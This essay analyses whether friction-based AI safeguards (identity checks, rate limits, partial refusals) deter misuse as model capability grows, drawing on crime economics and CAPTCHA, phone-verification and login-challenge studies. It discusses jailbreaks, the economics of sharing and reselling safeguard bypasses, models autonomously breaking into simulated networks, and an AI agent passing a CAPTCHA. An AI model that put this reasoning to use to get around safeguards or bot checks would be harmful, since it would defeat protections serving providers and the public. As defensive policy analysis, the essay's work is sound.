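# Does friction still deter misuse once AI capability is high enough?

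## What is friction, and what is claimed about it?

Companies that offer AI models to the public try to prevent misuse, meaning use by people who intend harm or who break the provider's rules on dangerous uses. Many of their safeguards leave misuse possible but make it slower, more expensive or more annoying, on the theory that most people will give up when they meet an obstacle. That is often true in ordinary life, but it is less clear that it holds for a model that could help someone steal millions of dollars or make a weapon, since a person who badly wants such a thing will put up with a lot.

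One common safeguard of this kind is the identity check, also called "know your customer" (KYC), a term from banking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced one in April 2026 for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Users who are asked to verify must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, photocopies or student cards, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The request can come when someone tries to reach certain capabilities or during routine checks, so many users sign up without ever seeing it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asks for similar documents before giving customers access to some models and features. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*,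 one person can verify only one account or organisation, and a customer who fails the check keeps the access they already had.

Providers also set rate limits, which restrict how much one account may use a service in a given time. In October 2026 a standard seat on OpenAI's Business plan came with 15 messages a month to the company's Pro models, and a premium seat with 50 a week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. Preventing misuse is only one reason for such caps. OpenAI's guide for developers also cites fair access for all customers, and its example of abuse is flooding the service with requests, not asking for help with a weapon. The caps also change with the company's products. In August 2026 OpenAI removed the limit on text chats for free users, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

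The last safeguard is the partial refusal, an answer that withholds the dangerous part, stays general, or comes from a weaker model. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives an example in which a user asks for the exact electrical set-up that will reliably light a fireworks display from a distance. A display crew might well need this information, but a bomb-maker could use it too. An older model, o3, supplied the figures. GPT-5 gave no figures but named the relevant safety standards, referred the user to the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a checklist of questions for the vendor and a calculation template with the numbers left blank.

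### Friction and barriers

All of these are friction, meaning that they make an act harder but not impossible. Friction can require more time, money or skill, or add annoyance or exposure. The identity check adds exposure because a user who plans a crime has to leave a name. The cap makes the user wait or pay for a second seat. The partial refusal requires skill because the user has to find the missing figures and know where they go. A barrier, by contrast, is a safeguard that removes the ability to do something. A speed bump is friction because a driver who doesn't mind the jolt can still race down the street, while a governor that keeps a bus engine below a set speed is a barrier.

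Whether a safeguard slows someone down or stops them depends on the person. An electrician could fill in a template's blanks in a few minutes, but a teenager who has never read a data sheet might get no further. A mechanic could probably remove the governor from the bus in an afternoon. So it always makes sense to ask whom a safeguard stops and for how long.

Providers settle for friction mainly because safeguards block more legitimate use the closer they come to the capability itself. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (2023). For example, a model that refuses to write anything about violence is as unhelpful to a novelist as to an extremist. A company can create a true barrier by declining to build or release a model, but then nobody can use it. Friction lets legitimate users through with some inconvenience. Anderljung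 and Hazell argue that blunter restrictions become justified as the possible harm grows.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a broad set of harmful requests in a domain such as biology, so its user does not need a new jailbreak for each question. Providers can defend against jailbreaks by adding a classifier, a separate automated system that scans requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as dangerous.

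Uplift is how much further a person gets with the AI system than with the other tools they could use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers measure it by comparing how people do on a task with the model and without it, for instance with only the internet. As uplift rises from near zero, safeguards prevent more harm, and people have more to gain by getting round them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

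The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, so anyone can download and run it without the developer's supervision. Nobody checks users' identities or limits how many messages they send, and Anderljung and Hazell point out that the developer cannot take back the release. Friction on a company's own service therefore protects mainly against misuse of capabilities that the best open-weight model lacks.

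### Why small obstacles have large effects

The general case for friction rests mostly on examples from outside AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, starts from a warning by another blogger, Scott Alexander, to beware trivial inconveniences. Alexander's main example was internet censorship in China. He got past it in an internet café there with a free tool, and local people had dozens of ways to do the same. He argued that the government could tolerate this because a small nuisance deters casual readers, and the people who bother to get around it mostly distrust the government already. Shops rely on the same effect when they advertise a $200 rebate on an $800 television, knowing that many buyers will never send in the form. In an auction experiment by Drazen Prelec and Duncan Simester, people who paid by credit card bid about twice as much for the same prize as people who paid cash.

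Alexander had no settled explanation for the pattern, but guessed at loss aversion and a lack of willpower. Apart from the auction, his evidence is anecdotal. More importantly, most of the people in his examples only mildly want what is on offer, such as a television rebate. Even in his best example of friction at work, the Chinese readers who seriously wanted foreign news got it, by his own account.

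A small obstacle can change how many people take a step without changing the final outcome. Countries that count everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out have far more registered donors than countries where people have to sign up. But the sociologist Kieran Healy has argued that this does not necessarily produce more organs for transplant, because in many countries the main limit is how hospitals organise the work.

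Mowshowitz ranks activities by friction on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 0 covers things that happen automatically or by default, level 1 things that are legal and everywhere, and level 2 things that are available but annoying to get. Levels 3 to 5 run from the tricky or illegal up to terrorism and nuclear weapons, which governments will "move the world" to stop. Only level 6, the physically impossible, is strictly a barrier. A shift of one level can transform an activity. Mowshowitz's example is American sports betting, which went from level 2 to level 1 when it moved onto phones and into broadcasts, and participation surged. He also concedes that complete protection against a determined fraudster or thief costs far too much, so people settle for enough friction that the thief doesn't bother. How much friction is enough depends on what the thief stands to gain.

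Mowshowitz also argues that some existing frictions are "load bearing", meaning that a system works only because something is tedious. Employers could read the applications they received because applying was a chore. Courts could cope because suing somebody is slow and expensive, and a shop could assume that a customer who bothered to ask for a refund probably deserved one. When AI takes the tedium away, the applications, lawsuits and claims multiply. He expects more capable systems to do the same to acts at levels 3, 4 and 5.

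Much of what has protected the public from would-be poisoners and hackers is friction, because the skills they need take years to learn. A capable model shortens that time, so its safeguards now serve to restore some of the friction. They may restore only a small part of it, since even a full week of work on a jailbreak is much shorter than a degree in microbiology.

### Who the safeguards face

How much friction is needed to deter misuse depends on who faces it. Curious or impulsive people, such as a teenager testing what a chatbot will say or a man in a rage, have little money or skill and may lose interest within hours. Petty criminals want a quick return and give up when the work stops being profitable. Skilled criminals can invest for a larger return; *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes criminal groups organised as service providers. Terrorists want the harm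 itself, so in principle they will put up with almost any friction, but they may lack the means to overcome it. Companies want a commercial advantage, for example through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they have engineers, budgets and a reputation to lose. States have the most money and skill, and can wait. Several of these types of actor already use AI to do harm. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cites lone attackers who used it to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups that used it in combat and daily operations, and states that used it in cyberattacks.

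These people differ in which resources they have, so ranking them on a single scale from weak to strong would be a mistake. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) scores each actor separately on money, infrastructure, knowledge of the field and the time they can give to a task. A small cell of home-grown extremists might have little money and poor equipment but know the field well and have plenty of time. A safeguard that makes misuse more expensive could stop such a cell, but one that only makes it take longer would hardly hinder it.

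### The claim in three strengths

The claim that a valuable enough capability overrides friction can mean three quite different things.

- **Weak:** some people always get through.
- **Middle:** the people who would do the most harm get through.
- **Strong:** friction no longer reduces total harm.

A little arithmetic keeps them apart. Take one type of misuser. Let N be the number of people of that type, p the share who get past the safeguard, h the harm each does with the model, and d the harm each does by other means if the safeguard stops them. Suppose also that without the safeguard everyone gets through, and that those who get past it can do as much harm as before. The harm that friction averts is then

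N × (1 − p) × (h − d),

and the total is the sum over all types. On the weak claim, p is above zero for somebody. On the middle claim, p is close to 1 for the types with the largest h. The strong claim needs the whole sum to be close to zero, which happens if nearly everyone who matters gets through, or if those who don't can do almost as much damage some other way. That second route is displacement, a shift by deterred people to another method, supplier or target. The term h − d is uplift again, in units of harm.

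The middle claim does not imply the strong one. Suppose 1,000 petty fraudsters would each steal $1,000 with a model's help, and one skilled gang would steal $9 million. If friction makes nine in ten of the fraudsters give up fraud but doesn't affect the gang, it averts $900,000 of the $10 million loss, or 9%. With ten times as many fraudsters, it averts nearly half the loss, even though the gang still steals $9 million. Fraud may well follow this pattern. With biological weapons, a single success could outweigh all the petty harm combined, which would make the middle and strong claims nearly equivalent.

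The weak claim is hardly worth disputing. Friction by definition leaves the act possible, and one documented case of a person who met a safeguard and got past it settles the matter. (A person who got help from a model that put up no resistance proves nothing either way.)

Evidence for the middle claim has to show who gets through as well as how many. Useful evidence would compare the hours, money and skill needed to defeat a safeguard with what each type of misuser has, and would record who persisted after a refusal or a ban. In the claim's favour, the people whom friction stops most easily often could not have done much damage anyway. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats hobby hackers as generally unable to attack critical infrastructure. But that judgement assumes hobbyists rely on their own skill, and a model with high uplift would change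 it. If an impulsive person had an expert's help, a small obstacle might prevent great harm. Such successes are hard to observe because people who give up leave little trace.

The strong claim needs the most evidence, because testing it requires counts of actual harm before and after a safeguard was introduced, including harm by people who went elsewhere. Almost no such counts exist for AI. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and similar crimes is well documented, but systematic data on how common and serious it is remain limited. Computer security and the control of drug ingredients have much longer records.

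## When does a capability become worth the trouble?

How much friction people put up with depends on what they expect to get in return. Economists have a simple way to write this down. A person will try to misuse an AI system if

pV − c − qL > A.

V is the value of success to that person, p is the chance of success, and c is the burden of the friction in time, money and annoyance. q is the chance of getting caught, and L is what the person would then lose. A is the value of the best alternative, such as an honest job, a different crime, or the same crime with another tool.

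Suppose a scheme would bring a fraudster $20,000 if it worked, and he gives it an even chance, so pV is $10,000. Getting past the safeguards would take $1,000 worth of time and money. He puts the chance of getting caught at 5% and the loss if caught at $60,000, so qL is $3,000. That leaves an expected gain of $6,000. If he could make $4,000 some other way in the same time, he goes ahead. Another $2,000 of friction would remove his reason to go ahead, and so would a rise in the chance of getting caught from 5% to 9%.

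The most friction a person will bear is therefore pV − qL − A. A safeguard deters anyone for whom it adds more friction than that.

The idea comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. In Becker's account, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by using his time and other resources elsewhere. People become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does. Becker's formula weighs the income from an offence against the probability of conviction and the punishment, but has no separate terms for effort or the chance of failure. The version here gives each its own term because most AI safeguards work by changing them.

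Becker also measured payoffs in utility rather than dollars, so his theory can account for attitudes to risk. In dollars, only the product qL matters, so doubling the penalty while halving the chance of getting caught changes nothing. People with experience of the courts believed that certainty deters more than severity, and Becker showed that this would follow if offenders like taking risks. Later research on deterrence also favours certainty, according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies criminology to rule-breaking by AI models. If that carries over to misuse, a safeguard that makes users easier to identify should deter more than an equally large increase in the penalty.

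### Impulse, ignorance and ideology

The inequality best fits people who commit crimes for money. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that criminals who prey on internet users have finite gains and non-zero costs, and must make a profit in expectation. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a thief who gets into a bank account because he knows the name of the owner's dog. This works occasionally, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. So an attack may not be worth attempting on a mass scale even when p is above zero and V is large.

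A man in a rage doesn't make this calculation. *Crime and punishment* (2007), a later paper that shares Becker's title, distinguishes crimes with "passional" causes from those with rational ones. Friction may deter impulsive people more than the trouble it adds would suggest, because V falls while they wait. *Quantile and Distribution Treatment Effects on the Treated with Possibly Non-Continuous Outcomes* (2024), a paper on statistical method, includes a model of crime in which people compare offending with legal work, but random events, such as an unexpected opportunity, can change their choice. With enough randomness, each increase in friction deters a few more people, and there is no sharp level at which they all stop.

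People also act on beliefs that can be wrong, and Becker explicitly did not assume perfect knowledge. A teenager who thinks the provider passes every refused request to the police will stay away even if q is close to zero, while one who has read that jailbreaks are easy may waste a weekend trying them. Safeguards can therefore deter by reputation, but one widely shared account of somebody getting past them could undo that effect.

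Ideologically motivated attackers are the hardest to deter. For a terrorist who wants mass casualties, V can't sensibly be given a monetary value, and someone who expects to die in the attack has little to lose, so L may be close to zero. The inequality then holds at almost any level of friction, and safeguards can stop such people only by using up their resources or lowering their chance of success.

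### What happens as the prize grows

A worked example shows how deterrence weakens. Suppose 10,000 people might misuse a model, anyone who gets past the safeguards succeeds (p = 1), nobody gets caught (q = 0), and nobody has an alternative (A = 0). Each person then tries if V is greater than c. Because A is zero, V can include only uplift.

People differ enormously in what they stand to gain, so we model V with a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of V follows a bell curve. With a median of $100 and a standard deviation of 2 in natural logs, about two-thirds of people value success at between $14 and $740, and the top 1% value it at more than $10,000. These figures are invented, but for most crime it is realistic to assume that a few people have far more to gain than the rest.

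Friction of $1,000 would be ten times the median value. The natural log of 10 is 2.3, which is 1.15 standard deviations here. In a bell curve, 12.5% of people lie more than 1.15 standard deviations above the middle, so about 1,250 of the 10,000 would still be willing. If a better model makes success worth ten times as much to everyone, the median person values it at $1,000 and half of them are willing. If it makes success worth a thousand times as much, about 99% are willing.

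| Rise in everyone's V | Willing to pay $1,000 | Their share of all the value | Friction needed to get back to 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 80% | $1,000 |
| Tenfold | 50% | 98% | $10,000 |
| Hundredfold | 87.5% | over 99.9% | $100,000 |
| Thousandfold | 99% | over 99.9% | $1,000,000 |

Friction has to rise in proportion to a capability's value to keep deterrence constant. Honest customers face the same safeguards, so friction can rise that much only if it burdens misusers far more than everyone else.

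The third column is relevant to the claim that the most harmful people get through. Even before V rises, $1,000 of friction deters seven in eight people, but the remaining eighth hold 80% of the total potential gain. If harm is roughly proportional to gain, as it is for thieves, the safeguard stops most misusers but only a fifth of the harm. After V rises tenfold, it still stops half the people, but only about 2% of the harm. A provider that counted deterred users would think its safeguard was working long after it had stopped preventing much harm.

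Small increases in friction also become less effective. At the start, doubling the friction to $2,000 cuts the number of willing people from 1,250 to about 670. After the thousandfold rise, the same doubling cuts it from about 9,900 to 9,750.

The change is more sudden when people differ less. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, only 1% are willing at the start, but half are after a tenfold rise and 99% are after a hundredfold rise. When people are similar, a safeguard can therefore seem to work almost perfectly until shortly before it fails.

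### Three ways that capability changes the sum

A more capable model can affect V, p and c, and the effects differ.

Greater AI capability raises V by putting more valuable targets within reach. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

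Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

Suppose a criminal would value control of such a network at $100,000. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been almost useless to him, so even a trivial obstacle would have deterred him from using it. If GPT-6.2 Astra worked as well against a real company, he would put up with friction that seemed to him as bad as losing nearly $100,000. Running the model costs only $168, so almost all the deterrence would come from the safeguards and the risk of arrest.

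The model would probably succeed less often on a real network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Both inflate p, the chance of success. But even if the model succeeded only one time in ten, the criminal would accept $10,000 of friction. The institute also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public can do with it, but it does help estimate V, the value of what lies behind those safeguards.

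Capability also raises p, most of all for people without skill. One part of OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" level of cyber capability is that a model can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, so its user does not need to know how to attack them. Say that a better model raises an expert's chance of success from 60% to 90% and a novice's from 1% to 50%, on a crime worth $20,000 to either. The expert's tolerance for friction rises by half, from $12,000 to $18,000, and the novice's rises fiftyfold, from $200 to $10,000. A safeguard that costs either of them $1,000 would deter the novice before the improvement but not after it, and would not deter the expert in either case.

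Finally, capability lowers c when AI does the tedious work. Forty hours of that work cost $1,000 if a person values their time at $25 an hour. If an AI agent can do it for $20, the share of people willing to try in the example above rises from 12.5% to 79%, even if V stays the same. A fall in c also multiplies the effect of a rise in V. If c falls to a tenth and V rises tenfold, the effect is the same as a hundredfold rise in V alone. This affects safeguards that rely on tedium most, and has the least effect on those that record a user's name.

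Most of the change in ordinary cybercrime so far seems to be of this last kind. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that AI had made attackers faster and more persistent and reduced their costs, but that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new capability. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals. Cheaper attacks can still do a lot of damage, because the bank thief's trick becomes profitable once a machine can look up a million dogs' names for almost nothing.

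All three effects count only to the extent that the person couldn't have got the same thing elsewhere. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines the marginal risk of AI as the threats it introduces or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods. If the criminal in the example could get $90,000 of his $100,000 by hiring a human hacker, he would tolerate only $10,000 of friction before giving up on the model. He would be easy to deter from using the model, but deterring him would achieve little because he would hire the hacker instead. Freely downloadable models are another alternative. In 2025 they trailed the best models at hacking by 6 to 10 months in the AI Security Institute's tests, and the institute has since measured a smaller gap.

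### When users share the cost

The examples so far assume that every user bears the full cost of getting past a safeguard, but often only one has to. Suppose a workaround costs $50,000 to develop. In the original population, with a median V of $100, about 9 people in 10,000 would find that worth paying. But if the developer resells it to 1,000 buyers, each buyer's share is $50. About 64% of the population would pay that much, which is far more people than the 1,000 needed.

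*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, another paper by Herley, draws this distinction for attacks on internet users. A scalable attack takes almost the same effort however many people it hits, while a targeted attack takes effort for each victim. As a result, scalable attacks reach far more people. Herley explained to Threatpost, in *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, that when rewards grow in proportion to the number of victims and costs grow more slowly, "you attack everyone as often as possible". A shared bypass scales in a similar way, because many attackers can use it without each having to develop their own.

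Whoever developed the bypass wants to make money, so sharing it may not bring the price down to $50. A seller with no competitors would earn the most by charging about $2,300. About 580 of the 10,000 people would buy at that price, bringing in about $1.3 million, and buyers would face more friction than the $1,000 in the earlier example. But revenue of $1.3 million from a $50,000 investment would attract rivals, and competition would push the price towards cost. If everyone willing to share the cost did so, each would pay a little over $5, and about 93% of the population would take part. If somebody published the method for fun or prestige, the price would fall to zero.

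An estimate of what it costs an expert to defeat a safeguard is therefore only an upper limit on c for the typical misuser, and possibly a very loose one. c also depends on how many people can use the same bypass and how long it lasts. If the provider closes the hole after 50 people have bought access, the cost rises back to $1,000 each. A universal jailbreak spreads the cost even further.

Some kinds of effort are harder to share. A provider can require every customer to submit their own identity document, although a reseller can get around this by letting a thousand people use a single verified account.

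### Long projects

Long projects can work in the defender's favour because small drops in the chance of success at each step compound. If someone needs to complete ten steps and has a 90% chance of success at each, the chance of completing all ten is about 35% (0.9^10). If friction lowers the chance at each step to 70%, perhaps because the model gives vague answers, the chance of completing the project falls to about 3%. For a project worth $1 million, this reduces the expected value, pV, from about $350,000 to about $28,000, so a person who would have to spend $100,000 on equipment and materials drops it.

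The argument for friction that some people can bypass is strongest for projects that continue outside the computer. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that designing a new toxin is a problem only if someone can also produce and distribute it, which takes physical ingredients. It notes that chemical weapons controls focus on those ingredients rather than on information about toxicity. A jailbreak doesn't help with the later steps, so a weakness at any step still lowers the chance that the whole plan succeeds.

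The arithmetic holds only if each step gets one attempt and the steps fail independently. If a person can try each step twice, a 70% chance of success per step becomes 91%, and the chance of finishing all ten goes back up to 39%, slightly better than before the friction. With three tries per step, it reaches 76%. Retries help only if people can tell that a step has failed and are able to repeat it. A hacker usually sees at once that a password was wrong, but someone following subtly bad laboratory advice may find out only at the end, after using up materials that were hard to get.

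The independence assumption is wrong when one bypass works for every step. If a universal jailbreak gets a person past the safeguards for the first request, it will probably work for the other nine too. The person then faces the friction only once, at the start, and dividing the project into steps gives no further protection.

The argument is weakest when the AI does all the steps itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that the AI Security Institute estimated would take people 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If the steps were equally difficult, a 30% success rate would correspond to about 96% at each step. Raising that to 99% would raise the overall rate from 30% to 72%. Multiplying success rates across many steps protects against clumsy novices, but it also means that small gains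 in reliability have large effects.

Models are also getting better at recovering from their mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model can carry out an entire attack, including adapting its plan and recovering from failures. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average and GPT-6 Astra 59%. A user who hands the whole job to such a model only has to get it to start.

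## What has computer security found about defences that work by nuisance?

Website operators have long dealt with people who hand tedious jobs to machines or cheap labour. A spammer may need thousands of email accounts, so sites put a small obstacle in front of each sign-up or login. Attackers can pay to get past most of these obstacles, and many sellers of such services publish their prices, so researchers can measure in dollars what the friction costs attackers and study who still pays.

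### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading a row of distorted letters, that most people can solve easily but software originally could not. It makes bulk sign-ups tedious because a person has to type each answer. In 2006 somebody advertised for a full-time CAPTCHA solver, and within a few years companies were selling the service.

In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. As customers of eight services, they sent each one a puzzle every five minutes for up to four months. They also signed up as workers to see which websites the puzzles came from. The services charged $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles. At all but one of them, 86–89% of the answers were correct, and the median answer took 14 seconds. The researchers estimated that the industry could solve about a million puzzles a day.

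Competition pushed prices down quickly. Workers earned as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 and as little as 50 cents by 2010, as employers looked for cheaper labour in countries such as Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Harder puzzles only slowed the solvers down. When Microsoft started using a test that required telling cats from dogs, one service took five weeks to offer solutions, at $4 per thousand instead of the usual $2.

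Software played only a small part in solving puzzles at the time. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 program that solved 30% of puzzles would need about 65 million attempts to become cheaper than workers at 50 cents per thousand puzzles, and websites could change their puzzles long before then. The owner of one solving service had tried automation and called it "a big waste of time".

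Software can now solve many common CAPTCHAs at least as well as people do, but the price of having them solved has hardly changed. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv et al., 2014) put the price of human solvers at 70 cents per thousand. In 2025, services that used AI still advertised around a dollar or less per thousand for common types. Human labour was already so cheap that automating the work could save little. A bigger change is that people no longer need to buy the service separately. In July 2025, a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser on a person's behalf, posted screenshots of it ticking an "I am not a robot" box while doing another task. Someone who gives such an agent a task may never know that the site had a check.

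CAPTCHAs therefore failed as barriers within a decade, but they still reduced the profits from abuse. Motoyama and colleagues give the example of email spam, which earned roughly a thousandth of a cent per message. At a tenth of a cent per puzzle, a spammer recovered the cost of a new account's CAPTCHA after about 100 messages, so a provider could make spamming accounts unprofitable by shutting them down sooner. If solving cost a tenth as much, the provider would have to act within ten messages. The same service owner said that only five to ten of his thousands of customers generated 75% of the traffic. This is one man's account, but it fits the idea that a small fee drives out casual spammers and leaves the efficient ones.

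### Phone verification

Many sites use their more demanding checks only on sign-ups that look suspicious. By 2010 Google was sending codes to people's phones when, for example, several sign-ups came from the same internet address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand, became hard to buy at any price.

Thomas and colleagues spent ten months studying the market for phone-verified Google accounts. They bought 4,695 accounts and examined a random sample of 300,000 more. Sellers charged $85 to $500 per thousand, 10 to 100 times the price of accounts without phone verification. The purchased accounts all worked at first, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month. At that rate, a buyer who paid $150 per thousand paid about $470 for every thousand accounts that lasted the month.

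Falling prices were also an early sign that the defence was failing. They dropped by 30–40% as sellers switched to free internet phone numbers, which let them create as many as 25 verified accounts for each CAPTCHA they solved. Google then blocked or restricted the phone carriers that sellers abused most, and Thomas and colleagues found that the price went back up. But when they bought accounts again three months later, the sellers had adapted. The carrier behind 80% of the earlier accounts now supplied only 12%, and some of the rest came from internet phone services the researchers had not seen before.

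Prices today are similar. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of phone verification for a fake account on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries (*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, 2025). In the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia (University of Cambridge, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, 2025). Prices are higher in Japan and Australia because of the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID.

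Prices also differ by platform, with a verification costing an average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", The Jerusalem Post reported. The advertised prices don't account for failed attempts. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% of the time with another. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate would make each successful verification cost nearly five times the advertised price.

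It is harder to tell whether expensive verification reduces abuse or only makes it cost more, because both studies measured prices much better than abuse. Anton Dek, the other leader of the Cambridge study, thinks expensive SIM cards are "likely to suppress" malicious activity. That seems right for schemes with thin margins. At Japanese prices, a thousand verifications cost $4,930, which would make a scam that expects to earn $1,000 from them unprofitable. But a government running a propaganda campaign could easily afford that price.

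High prices in one country also do little to deter misuse if buyers can use accounts from another. Someone can use a Facebook account registered in Russia to post about American elections, and few readers will notice. But WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, so anyone posing as a local needs a local number. The Cambridge researchers found that prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp accounts and 12% for Telegram accounts in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram accounts. They suspect that influence operations were driving up demand. If so, some buyers were willing to pay more when they needed accounts in a particular country.

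Legal restrictions have had a similarly limited effect so far. After Russia banned third-party account registration, sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, but some kept selling other countries' numbers from inside Russia. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* even describes a Chinese-language shop advertising TikTok accounts that have supposedly passed China's real-name check.

### Login challenges

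Logins offer better evidence about which attackers give up, because a provider can watch different attackers meet the same obstacle. When someone enters the right password from an unfamiliar country or device, Google may issue a challenge, which asks for more proof that they own the account. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined how hijackers fared against these challenges in early 2018. The data covered 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers (who trick people into revealing their passwords) and 453 to attackers targeting particular people.

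The table gives the share of challenges that attackers failed, skipped or abandoned.

| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the owner's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Approve a prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The figures for stating a phone number rest on small samples, except those for phishers. Text-message codes showed a clear pattern, stopping every bot but only about three quarters of the targeted attempts. The result for bots may overstate the strength of the challenges, since some bots might only have been checking whether a password worked. But that is also a reason why friction is so effective against them, because a bot's operator can move on to the next account on a list, while someone who wants a particular politician's email has no substitute.

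The attackers differed more in how much each account was worth to them than in motive. Google's *New research* (2019) describes criminal groups that break into a single account for about $750 and keep trying for a month or more if the first attempt fails. They want money, as most bot operators presumably do, but they earn it from one account instead of thousands. This fits the argument in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attackers who put effort into each victim have to choose victims worth more than average. Google estimates that only one user in a million faces this level of risk.

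The defence is also weaker than the table suggests, because the percentages are per challenge, not per victim, and attackers can try again. If a targeted attacker has a 24% chance of passing each text-message challenge and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 75% chance of getting in. The true figure may be lower, since a victim who spots one trick will probably spot the next. Doerfler and colleagues found that successful targeted attackers faced one to nine challenges, while unsuccessful ones gave up after one to twelve.

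A challenge can be made stronger without making it more burdensome. The phone prompt requires only a tap, but it shows where the login is coming from, so the owner has a chance to notice something is wrong. A security key, a small device that responds only to the genuine website, is closer to a barrier against remote attackers. In the study, it stopped every phishing attempt in a small sample and both of the targeted attacks on accounts that used a key.

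These challenges also burden honest users. In an experiment with people signing in from familiar devices or networks, only 45% passed the text-message challenge and 35% passed the phone prompt. Most of the others skipped the challenge or gave up. Across all challenges, more than 97% of legitimate users got into their accounts within a short time. Google limits the burden by challenging only logins that look suspicious, so most people rarely face a challenge.

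### Why most weak targets escape

Most people with poor security never face an attacker who will spend a month on them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, tries to explain why. It cites a survey in which 90% of people shared passwords across accounts, yet it estimates that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. If people were only as safe as their weakest habit, many more would be victims.

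Their answer is that most attackers have to make a profit from a crowd. There are far too few attackers to study billions of internet users one by one, so each chooses a method and tries it on as many people as possible. In slightly simplified notation, Florêncio and Herley write the attacker's expected profit as

(1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N).

Here pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, s is the chance that a bank or other company prevents the loss, and C(N) is the cost of attacking N users. That cost includes attempts that yield nothing, so people with a rare weakness are often safe because most attempts would be wasted on users who lack it.

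Suppose a thief tries to get into bank accounts by guessing that each password is the name of the owner's dog. The guess works on one account in a thousand, and he makes $200 from each after the bank's fraud checks. He would earn $200,000 from a million accounts, but if finding each dog's name took $1 worth of effort, the search would take $1 million worth. The 1,000 people with bad passwords are safe because the effort spent on the other 999,000 would make the attack unprofitable.

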